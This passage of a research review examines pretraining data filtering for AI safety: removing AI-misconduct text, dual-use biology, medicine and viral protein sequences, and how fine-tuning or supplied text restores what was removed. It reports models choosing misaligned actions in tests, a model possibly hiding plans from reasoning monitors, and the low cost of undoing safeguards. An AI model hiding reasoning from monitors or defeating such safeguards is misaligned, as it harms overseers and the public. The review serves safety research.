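Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Many of the good examples showed an AI system considering the bad action and rejecting it, which would have been rare in the filtered model's training data. The effect persisted after ordinary fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples still chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven standard ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

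After this fine-tuning, the model trained on extra examples of AI misconduct behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to correct, as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

Random guessing would produce 50% bad choices on this test, so the ordinary model's 45% could reflect a poor grasp of the questions as much as a tendency to misbehave. Choosing well on a test is also easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't do long tasks. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a filter for fine-tuning data often reduced misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but its benefit was unclear when the researchers observed the models' behaviour.

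It is also unclear whether the effect survives the training that current models receive. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes conflicting results from experiments that added such documents late in pretraining. In one, the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning. In another, training in reasoning tended to erase it, and more realistic tests showed no clear benefit.

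### Does removal work better for knowledge than for dispositions?

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed dual-use biology from training data with more lasting success, and they propose a reason for the difference. Scientific knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, so a model that hasn't read them cannot easily reconstruct them. Dispositions, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, don't depend on any particular fact, so a model can acquire them from many kinds of text or from a little further training.

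If this is right, removing examples of bad behaviour should give little protection against someone who tries to bring the behaviour back, and most of the evidence fits. Maini and colleagues' model trained only on safe text was more likely to answer harmful requests after unrelated fine-tuning, and O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions of those models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that all of Tice and colleagues' models, including the one that had made the fewest bad choices beforehand, became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Models can even learn a trait from data after its visible examples have been removed. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that deleting the harmful actions from AI-generated training data did not reduce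 the misalignment that models learned from it.

However, removal changes how a model behaves when nobody is trying to corrupt it. With Welbl and colleagues' strictest training filter, the share of toxic openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 41%. Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced bad choices from 45% to 31%. The hypothesis is therefore more convincing as a claim about how durable filtering's effects on dispositions are than as a claim that there are none.

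Some researchers are more optimistic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studied removing knowledge, conjectures that its results extend to misalignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that carefully selecting pretraining data can build strong safeguards against harmful abilities and tendencies. Tice and colleagues' results support this conclusion if selection includes adding good examples, but they support removal alone much less.

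No experiment described here separately removed a body of knowledge and a disposition from the same data and then attacked both models in the same way. Existing comparisons use different filters, model sizes and tests, so the difference in results may not be due only to whether knowledge or a disposition was removed.

Some misconduct also requires knowledge. A model could hide a plan from its developers more easily if it had learned how they monitor its written reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest that it may still be worth filtering out technical discussions of such monitoring, even if developers leave most other text about AI in the training data.

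## Biology and medicine removed from a language model's training text

A language model should know little about a subject it never reads about, and two sets of experiments have measured how far this holds. O'Brien and colleagues removed dual-use biology from a model's training data, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed medicine, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, by deleting words and phrases instead of whole documents. In both cases, filtering kept out much of the knowledge and was harder to undo than the alternatives. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing information when given it.

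### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues at the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built their filter around WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but closely related to biological threats. The test's creators also collected 24,453 scientific papers on those topics and 66,360 on general biology.

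The main training set had about 410 million documents. To avoid running a classifier on all of them, the researchers searched for keywords first. They had a language model extract technical terms from the threat-related papers and dropped any term that appeared mostly in ordinary biology, which left 6,178 terms. The 91.58% of documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data without further checks.

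The second stage was a classifier, a small language model called ModernBERT-Large that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled texts. Most of the expert-labelled texts were scientific papers, which are very unlike typical web pages, so the researchers had another model rewrite some of them as articles, lectures and exams. The classifier read long documents in pieces, and if it gave any piece a probability above 1.05% of being threat-related, the filter removed the whole document. The researchers set the threshold this low because they preferred false alarms to misses.

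On a test set that included web pages, the keyword list flagged 98% of the threat-related documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were threat-related. Precision was probably much lower on ordinary web text, where such documents are rarer. Used alone, the list removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. When the researchers added the classifier and raised its threshold to 50%, the two stages removed only 0.94%. If that setting is roughly accurate, about nine in ten of the documents that the keyword list removed were harmless.

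Running both stages on all the data added 0.83% to the computing power needed to train the model. Producing labelled examples with large language models took about two-thirds of that extra computing power. This part need not grow with the size of the training set, so the overall percentage added could be smaller for a larger model.

### What the filtered models learned

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Training began with 500 billion tokens of web text and ended with 50 billion tokens that contained more science and more questions and answers. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text for the models trained on filtered data, so that these models also reached the total of 550 billion tokens.

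WMDP-Bio was a poor test of knowledge because a model could often pick the correct answer from the options alone. Always choosing the longest option scored 46%, compared with 53% for the unfiltered model. The researchers therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. They also ran a completion test, in which they showed the model only the question and calculated which of the four answers it gave the highest probability. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

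| Filter in the main phase | Filter in the final phase | Threat-related biology, multiple choice | Threat-related biology, completion | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

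On the completion test, every filtered model scored close to chance. On the multiple-choice test, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's 18-point lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from knowledge that got past the filter, and some from skill at ruling out implausible options. A filtered model and the unfiltered one each gained about two points after extra training on about 99,000 questions from other subjects, so the filtered models' lower scores were not simply due to less practice with multiple-choice questions.

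Filtering reduced general knowledge only slightly. Scores fell 1.7 points when the researchers used the keyword list throughout, and hardly at all when they added the classifier in the final phase. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing so much harmless text had so little effect, and concluded that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much.

That conclusion may overstate how well the filter works. To check that the models still understood legitimate biology, the researchers used school and college questions but left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with the threat-related topics. The test therefore did not measure damage to the models' knowledge of virology, where it would show first. The models were also weak, because the researchers stopped adding training data once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test. Meta's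 similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B scores 64.6% on the multiple-choice questions in the table, so a filter for a better model would have more knowledge to keep out.

### Circuit breaking

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity when the model processes a forbidden subject. In earlier tests, it was the most tamper-resistant of the methods for changing a trained model.

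Let h(x) be the list of numbers that represents a text x at some layer of the original model, and let h′(x) be the corresponding list after the change. Training pursues two goals:

for texts in the retain domain, keep h′(x) close to h(x)

for texts in the forget domain, bring h(x) · h′(x) / (‖h(x)‖ ‖h′(x)‖) to zero

The second expression is the overlap between the two directions. Suppose a layer uses only two numbers and originally represents a text about a pathogen as (3, 4). Circuit breaking might change this to (−4, 3), which has the same length but is perpendicular to the original. Later layers that had learned to respond to activity in the direction (3, 4) now receive none, and the model can't produce a sensible answer. The original parameters stay the same, and the changes are in small sets of extra parameters that the researchers added at six of the model's 32 layers.

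Another version used latent adversarial training, in which software disturbs the model's internal activity in whatever way best brings back the unwanted answers, and the model learns to resist the disturbance. The two versions performed about equally well overall.

Without tampering, circuit breaking and filtering were similarly effective. Scores were slightly lower with circuit breaking on the multiple-choice test and with filtering on the completion test. General abilities barely changed with either method. Circuit breaking worked better against one of two kinds of adversarial prompt, and filtering against the other.

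### Fine-tuning on the missing subject

The two approaches differed much more once the researchers changed the models' weights. They fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens from the threat-related papers, which included the sources of the test questions. This took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level early in this training. The filtered models also improved but still scored below the unfiltered model at the end. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

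Circuit breaking also failed when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which contained almost none of the missing biology. The knowledge was still in the model, and unrelated training was enough to uncover it. Fine-tuning on the same articles didn't affect the filtered models' scores, since those models had little hidden knowledge to uncover. A company could accidentally undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning an open-weight model on its own documents.

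O'Brien and colleagues call their models tamper-resistant but not tamper-robust, because any model would learn the subject with enough training on enough good data. They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost.

They expect the data to be the main obstacle. The whole WMDP collection, including its test questions and sections on other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they estimate that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands. Assembling dangerous material would also take more expertise than assembling a harmless substitute. The cost and expertise required should deter amateurs, but they are a weak barrier to a well-funded organisation with its own biologists.

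### Giving the model the answer

A model can use a fact given in the prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of threat-related papers. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract containing the answer.

The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when they were given it. Filtering had removed specialised facts but left the models able to read a scientific text and answer questions about it. The models with circuit breaking usually failed even when given the abstract, because the technique disrupts any processing of the subject, whether the facts come from memory or the prompt.

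Each method therefore covers a weakness of the other, and the researchers also trained models with both:

| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on threat-related papers | resisted | failed | resisted |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | failed | resisted | resisted |
| Fine-tuning and supplying the answer | failed | failed | failed |

Filtering combined with circuit breaking also resisted some adversarial prompts, and direct manipulation of the model's internal activity, better than filtering alone. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with relevant text supplied in the prompt. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and a filtered model can still use information it is given in the prompt. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can both fine-tune it and supply the text.

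The researchers point out that someone who can give a model the right paper could also read it without the model's help. That limits the harm if the person is an expert, but a novice might still benefit from the model's explanation. Models also increasingly find such papers themselves by searching the web.

### Teaching false facts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model wrong answers instead of just leaving it ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers in two ways and mixed the results into the final phase of training. One version changed names, numbers and technical terms but still looked plausible to a non-expert. The other replaced the content with a jumble of basic cell biology.

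The false texts slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test. On the other tests they didn't help, and they often raised the filtered models' scores. This may be because even false biology familiarises a model with the vocabulary, which helps it guess. Claude had also altered each paper separately, so the rewritten papers contradicted each other and the model had no consistent set of false beliefs to learn. Anthropic had earlier implanted false beliefs with documents written for the purpose, so the idea may work with more careful preparation.

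### Anthropic's filter

Several large companies say they filter dangerous material from their pretraining data. OpenAI mentions removing hazardous biosecurity knowledge in its documentation for the open-weight model it released in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The companies rarely give more detail. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the companies were "incredibly secretive", which she blamed on competition and worries about copyright.

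In a more detailed account published by Anthropic, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared six kinds of classifier on artificial test documents. A large Claude model with written instructions was the most accurate, but it would have cost too much to run on the whole training set. They chose a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, that was nearly as accurate.

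The filter reduced the model's score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary biology and chemistry, prose and code did not fall significantly. The result is encouraging but small, partly because the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

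They also had the large Claude model double-check what the small one had flagged. The model trained on the result did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The large model had come first in the earlier comparison but didn't help here, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents used in that comparison. A classifier's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered data and testing what it knows.

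### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is about the forbidden subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that such mixed pages are the norm for medicine. Only about 23% of the documents in their collection of educational web pages had no medical tokens. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the pages, but only half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Removing them would discard a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical phrases in the remaining pages.

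Models can learn from small amounts of leftover text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained short French quotations, and the model learned some basic French.

Rathi and Radford therefore classified individual tokens and tried two ways of removing the medical ones. The first, loss masking, leaves the text intact but drops the medical tokens from the training loss:

loss = Σ mₜ · ℓₜ

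Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t, and mₜ is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. In the invented sentence "The nurse will insert the catheter before lunch", the words "insert the catheter" are medical. The model reads them, which helps it make sense of "before lunch", but it isn't trained to predict them. The second method, token removal, also replaces the medical words with blanks, so the model can't learn anything from those words but has to learn from an incomplete sentence.

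Few datasets label text token by token, so Rathi and Radford made their own labels with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept 600 that concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Its neighbours also counted if they activated at least one, so the label covered whole phrases.

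This was too slow for the full training set, so they used the labels to train a small classifier. The classifier read each text forwards and backwards, because the meaning of a word such as "virus" can depend on what comes after it. Its predictions differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

Rathi and Radford compared a token filter with a document filter on models with 521 million parameters, varying the share of all tokens removed between 3% and 50%. For any given reduction in medical knowledge, the token filter did less damage to the models' ability to predict biology papers.

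### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as lost computing power. For unfiltered models, the loss on medical text falls predictably as the computing power used in training, C, increases:

L(C) = k · C^(−α)

where k and α are constants estimated from the results. Suppose a filtered model trained with computing power C_f ends up with a medical loss of L_f. The curve shows how much computing power, C_b, an unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

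With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power.

A 7,000-fold reduction in computing power corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller. The researchers gave larger models proportionally more text, so computing power grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters.

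| Filter on the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Slowdown on medicine | Unfiltered model with similar medical loss |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | about 30 | about 330 million parameters |
| Token removal | over 7,000 | about 20 million parameters |

The smallest model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the data. The slowdown also applies to someone who keeps training on filtered text. An attacker would use medical text, so restoring the knowledge wouldn't necessarily take 7,000 times as much computing power.

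Token filtering directly changes loss on medical text, so that measure may exaggerate the effect, but other tests also showed a large drop in performance. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, with no noticeable drop in other subjects except a slight one in biology. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' free-form answers to patients' questions as at least ten times less correct, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

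Both kinds of filtering had a stronger effect on larger models. Larger unfiltered models learn more medicine, while filtered models gain much less with size, so the gap between them widens. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, since a capable enough model might learn a subject from the few examples that get past the filter. Their largest model is very small by current standards, so the reversal could still appear in larger ones.

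The slowdown was about a tenth as large when filtering began 40% of the way through training instead of at the start. Randomly changing even a small share of the classifier's labels also made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold to remove more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

### Recovery after token filtering

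Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on the forget domain. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, recovery took this much medical text, relative to RMU:

| Method | Medical text needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
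| Loss masking | 3 times as much |
| Token removal | 13 times as much |

Before the fine-tuning, RMU looked like the most effective method by far, with a loss on medical text about three times as high as token removal's. Most of this advantage disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning. A developer who measured only the loss before release would have chosen RMU, the weakest safeguard.

Document filtering did much worse here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it outlasted circuit breaking by more than a factor of ten. The two experiments are hard to compare because Rathi and Radford measured how long a model took to fully catch up in predicting medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured test scores after a fixed amount of training. The subjects, filters and rival methods also differed. Still, the result suggests that a document filter's durability depends on how much relevant text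 it leaves behind. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list removed far more text than it needed to, which may have helped their filter last.

### Refusing questions about an unknown subject

A model that knows no medicine will still answer medical questions unless it learns to decline them, and its answers may be dangerously wrong. Earlier experiments suggested that such a model might struggle to learn this, since models trained on less toxic text were worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford tested whether it could by fine-tuning their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else.

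The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and was no more likely to refuse other requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents did badly because it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Refusing a whole subject is probably easy for a model that has never learned it, because the model only has to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because abusive text consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model has to understand how people use them. Document filtering may fail because it leaves enough scattered medical text to make familiar and unfamiliar words harder to distinguish, though the experiment did not test this.

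Another result supports the explanation. Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. Classifiers trained on the filtered models separated medical text from other text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer can therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse questions about one branch of medicine and answer those about another.

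### Does a monitored model need filtering?

Companies that keep their models on their own servers can screen every question and answer, so they may not need to filter the training data. A chatbot with web access can look up much of what the filter removed, and the test with supplied abstracts suggests that it will understand what it finds. The company therefore needs a monitor that blocks dangerous help wherever the information comes from. If the monitor worked reliably, it would also block the same help from a model that had memorised the information, so filtering would add no protection and would make the model less useful to biologists. The monitor would also be easier to update than the filter.

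The argument depends on the monitor being reliable. O'Brien and colleagues expect input classifiers to reduce successful attacks considerably but not to stop them all, and a jailbroken model that lacks the knowledge can reveal less. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model would have to work through an unfamiliar subject at length in its written reasoning, which would give a monitor more evidence to act on. This is plausible but untested in their work. The benefit of filtering for a closed model therefore depends on how often its monitor fails and how much of the missing knowledge the model can then find for itself.

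The objection doesn't apply to open-weight models or to closed models whose weights have been stolen, since people can run either without a monitor. Filtering is one of the few safeguards that remain, but O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a complete solution. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models become more capable. He thinks developers also need tamper-resistant ways to stop a model from reasoning about a dangerous subject, and nobody yet knows how to build them.

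Filtering could also help a company offer some users more help than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training one filtered model for everyone and giving vetted scientists access to a database of the removed material. The model's ability to use supplied text is a weakness in an open-weight model, but here it would let a virologist get expert help from a model that otherwise knows little virology.

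Alternatively, the company could continue training a copy of the filtered model on the missing text and offer that copy only to trusted users. Rathi and Radford think this would be fairly cheap for a developer, which already has the text, but still expensive for an attacker. Their evidence is indirect because they varied when filtering began and did not add medical text to a finished model.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* assumes that a company would have to train the filtered and unfiltered versions separately, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Anthropic instead proposes confining dual-use knowledge to removable parts of a single model. It also notes that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

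## Viral sequences removed from protein models

Protein databases record the organism each protein comes from, so a developer can remove viral data with few mistakes. Filtering text is harder because it requires judging which passages concern a forbidden subject. The developers of at least two biological models removed viral data before releasing the weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, by Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, measured how much ability such a filter removes and how difficult that ability is to restore. The UK AI Security Institute published the study in October 2026, with co-authors from Oxford, the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere.

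### What a protein language model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists write each of the 20 standard kinds as a letter. During training, software hides some of the letters in a protein, and the model estimates how likely each amino acid is at each hidden position. *ESM Cambrian*, from the non-profit research organisation Biohub, introduces a recent family of these models and compares the task to filling in the blanks in "To be or not to be".

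If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct amino acid, then

loss = −(average of ln p over the hidden positions)

The loss is measured in nats. A model that guessed evenly among the 20 amino acids would have a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. A loss of 1.05 nats means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely amino acids.

Mutations that break a protein rarely survive, so existing sequences contain information about which changes a protein tolerates. A model that has learned these patterns can estimate the effect of a mutation without training on any laboratory measurements:

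score = ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid)

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 40% and the new one 2%, the score is ln(0.02/0.40), or about −3.0, which suggests that the mutation would damage the protein. To test a model, researchers rank many mutations by score and compare that ranking with one from laboratory results, using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

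For viral proteins, this knowledge is dual-use. Biohub lists an early warning system for COVID-19 among the applications of earlier ESM models, but the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

### The exclusions in ESM3-open and Evo 2

Developers usually release specialised biological models with open weights, which rules out an output filter as a lasting safeguard. Refusal training isn't much use either, because most of these models complete sequences and don't hold conversations. The remaining option is to filter the training data, and there was evidence that a protein model's performance depends closely on how many similar sequences it was trained on.

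In 2024, the start-up EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a protein model with 1.4 billion parameters. The company removed viral sequences from the training data, along with the proteins of organisms on the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* presents the removal as a safety measure. The company also deleted 14% of the keywords that users could include in prompts, because they related to viruses or toxins.

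To measure the effect, EvolutionaryScale trained a second model with the same computing power but without the filter. The table shows how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results.

| Proteins | Unfiltered model | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Other | 0.46 | 0.45 |

ESM3-open does about as well on viral proteins as a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another in nature, a table that contains no information about any particular protein. The filter had much less effect on predictions of viral proteins' shapes, whose accuracy fell from 0.60 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Outside scientists who reviewed the planned release agreed unanimously that its benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

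Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, works with DNA instead of proteins. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes all animals and plants. The model was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses.

Such precautions are unusual. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models other than large language models.

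### ESM-2 models with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models first developed at Meta. They trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public collection of about 49.5 million protein sequences. Each filter removed everything that the narrower ones removed, and more:

| What the filter removed | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
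|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses and similar proteins from other organisms | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |

The last filter is meant to keep a model from learning about viral proteins from similar non-viral ones. Viruses and their hosts sometimes exchange genes, so some non-viral proteins closely resemble viral ones. Because of the expense, the researchers trained the largest model only on the unfiltered data and on the data left by each of the two widest filters.

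The models were tested on predicting hidden amino acids, ranking mutations, and contact prediction. Contact prediction means identifying pairs of amino acids that are at least 24 positions apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds.

With all viruses removed, the loss of ability on viral proteins grew with the size of the model:

| Parameters | Increase in loss on viral proteins (nats) | Change in correlation for viral mutations |
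|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

The changes in correlation were statistically significant only for the two largest models. In contact prediction, the largest model's precision on viral proteins fell by 2.8 percentage points.

Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The loss stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's at every size, and contact prediction improved slightly at 3 billion parameters. Filtering out viral proteins therefore seems to do very little harm elsewhere, unlike filtering out toxic text or medicine, which somewhat reduced performance on related subjects.

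The gap widens because unfiltered models learn more about viruses as they get larger, while filtered models have little viral data to learn from. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models' correlation for viral mutations rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for the filtered models. The filtered models therefore improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral mutations, compared with 99% as much on non-viral mutations. The 95% confidence interval for the 36% figure is wide, from 13% to 60%, but still far below 99%. Rathi and Radford saw the same widening gap when they removed medical content from text models' training data.

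Removing similar proteins as well as viral ones increased the effect, especially in large models. At 3 billion parameters, the wider filter added 0.086 nats to the 0.173 in the table, but it made no detectable difference at 8 million. Larger models are probably better at applying what they learn from similar proteins.

The researchers trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between sizes. They also stopped after 150,000 training updates, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2. The filter's effect was still growing at that point, so longer training would probably have increased it.

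### Differences between virus families

The increase in loss varied widely between virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the total increase across the families with enough test sequences to compare. The next family accounted for less than 7%.

The results of the mutation tests were almost as uneven. Only 6 of the 31 viral datasets concerned retroviruses, but they accounted for just over half of the total decline, with correlations falling by 0.342 on average. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that performance had fallen. The average change on nine datasets from the influenza family was −0.018.

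Maiwald and colleagues' explanation is that a filter can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned. The largest unfiltered model had a loss of 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next-best family, roughly equivalent to choosing evenly among three amino acids for retroviruses and five for the other family. In general, filtering did the most damage on the families that the unfiltered models predicted best. ESM-2 is weaker on viruses than some other protein models, and a filter might have a broader effect on a model that would have learned more about them.

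A large average drop in a model's performance on viruses is a poor guide to the drop on any particular virus, which matters for safety. In the 650-million-parameter model, removing all viral sequences from the training data increased the loss by 0.070 nats for pathogens on official biosecurity lists, compared with 0.361 nats for other viruses in human-infecting families. A developer who reported only the average would make the filter look more effective against the listed pathogens than it was.

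None of the three tasks measures how useful a model would be for causing harm. Nobody has yet established how a change in loss or correlation relates to biological risk.

### The cost of restoring the missing ability

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed and counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the cost of the computing power, assuming a rental price of $4 an hour for an H100, a processor common in AI data centres. The costs are given as ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

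| Parameters | Predicting hidden amino acids | Ranking viral mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1–1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The figures for hidden amino acids come from the models with the widest filter and the group of viruses on which performance took longest to recover. For the 3-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning used at most about 0.4% as much data as the original training.

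After fine-tuning, performance on some individual mutation datasets remained below the unfiltered model's level. The models also became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins, which would matter little to someone interested only in viruses. At 650 million parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins increased by 0.011–0.026 nats, while fine-tuning closed a gap of about 0.4 nats on the viral proteins most affected by the filter.

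Larger models learned more from each step of fine-tuning, but they cost more to restore because they had further to improve. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but it would have to rise a long way first. Even if a model with 30 billion parameters cost a hundred times as much to restore as one with 3 billion, a much steeper increase than the one between the two largest models in the study, the bill would be only about $8,000.

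Some of the knowledge excluded from Evo 2 can also be recovered. The AI company Scale and its research partners did this with the 7-billion-parameter version in less than an hour on one H100 GPU. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so experiments on it can show improvement but not how much of the lost ability has returned.

### Tamper-resistant but cheap to undo

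Maiwald and colleagues also estimate the cost of undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter, which O'Brien and colleagues had tested with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. They expect one such run to take about 10 hours on a single H200, a newer processor that rents for around $5 an hour, for a total of about $50. They give $100 as an upper limit. Fully reversing the filter may cost more, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still scored somewhat below the unfiltered one at the end of fine-tuning.

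Yet this filter was the most tamper-resistant safeguard anyone had tested on an open-weight language model. Most other safeguards fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, and 300 steps would cost $1.50 at the price of the *Deep Ignorance* run. The filter lasts more than thirty times as long, but removing it still costs only about $50 because fine-tuning a model of this size is so cheap.

The estimate assumes that a suitable dataset is already available, which may not be true for dangerous biology in text form. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the dataset would cost tens of thousands of dollars, which would be several hundred times the cost of the computing. Someone would also need some skill in machine learning, though GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) warns that AI coding agents are making the technical part easier.

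Filtering protein data offers much less protection because most of the relevant sequences are already public, with labels that identify the virus. Developers can use these labels to filter precisely, but anyone else can use them to find the removed sequences. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of collecting data out of their estimate, an omission they consider reasonable for protein models but perhaps not for others.

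### Filtering as a reason to release weights

Filtering gives reason to expect that people who use an openly released model without modifying it will get less help with viruses. It does not show that the model is safe in the hands of someone with a small budget, basic technical skills and a harmful aim. A developer deciding whether to release such a model should assume that others can restore what the filter removed, and include that possibility when judging the risk.

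The benefit of filtering also depends on whether unfiltered models are available. Meta's original ESM-2 models, with up to 15 billion parameters, had no viral filter and are still free to download. A person who wants an open model trained on viral proteins may therefore not need to undo the filtering in another model.

For its 2026 release of ESM Cambrian, which has up to 6 billion parameters, Biohub relied instead on safety evaluations. According to the *ESMC 6B* model card, its safety team evaluated how much the model could help with tasks relevant to misuse, and the results informed the decision to publish the weights. Biohub's online platform detects and restricts keywords and sequences connected with controlled pathogens and toxins, but those checks don't apply to anyone who downloads the model.

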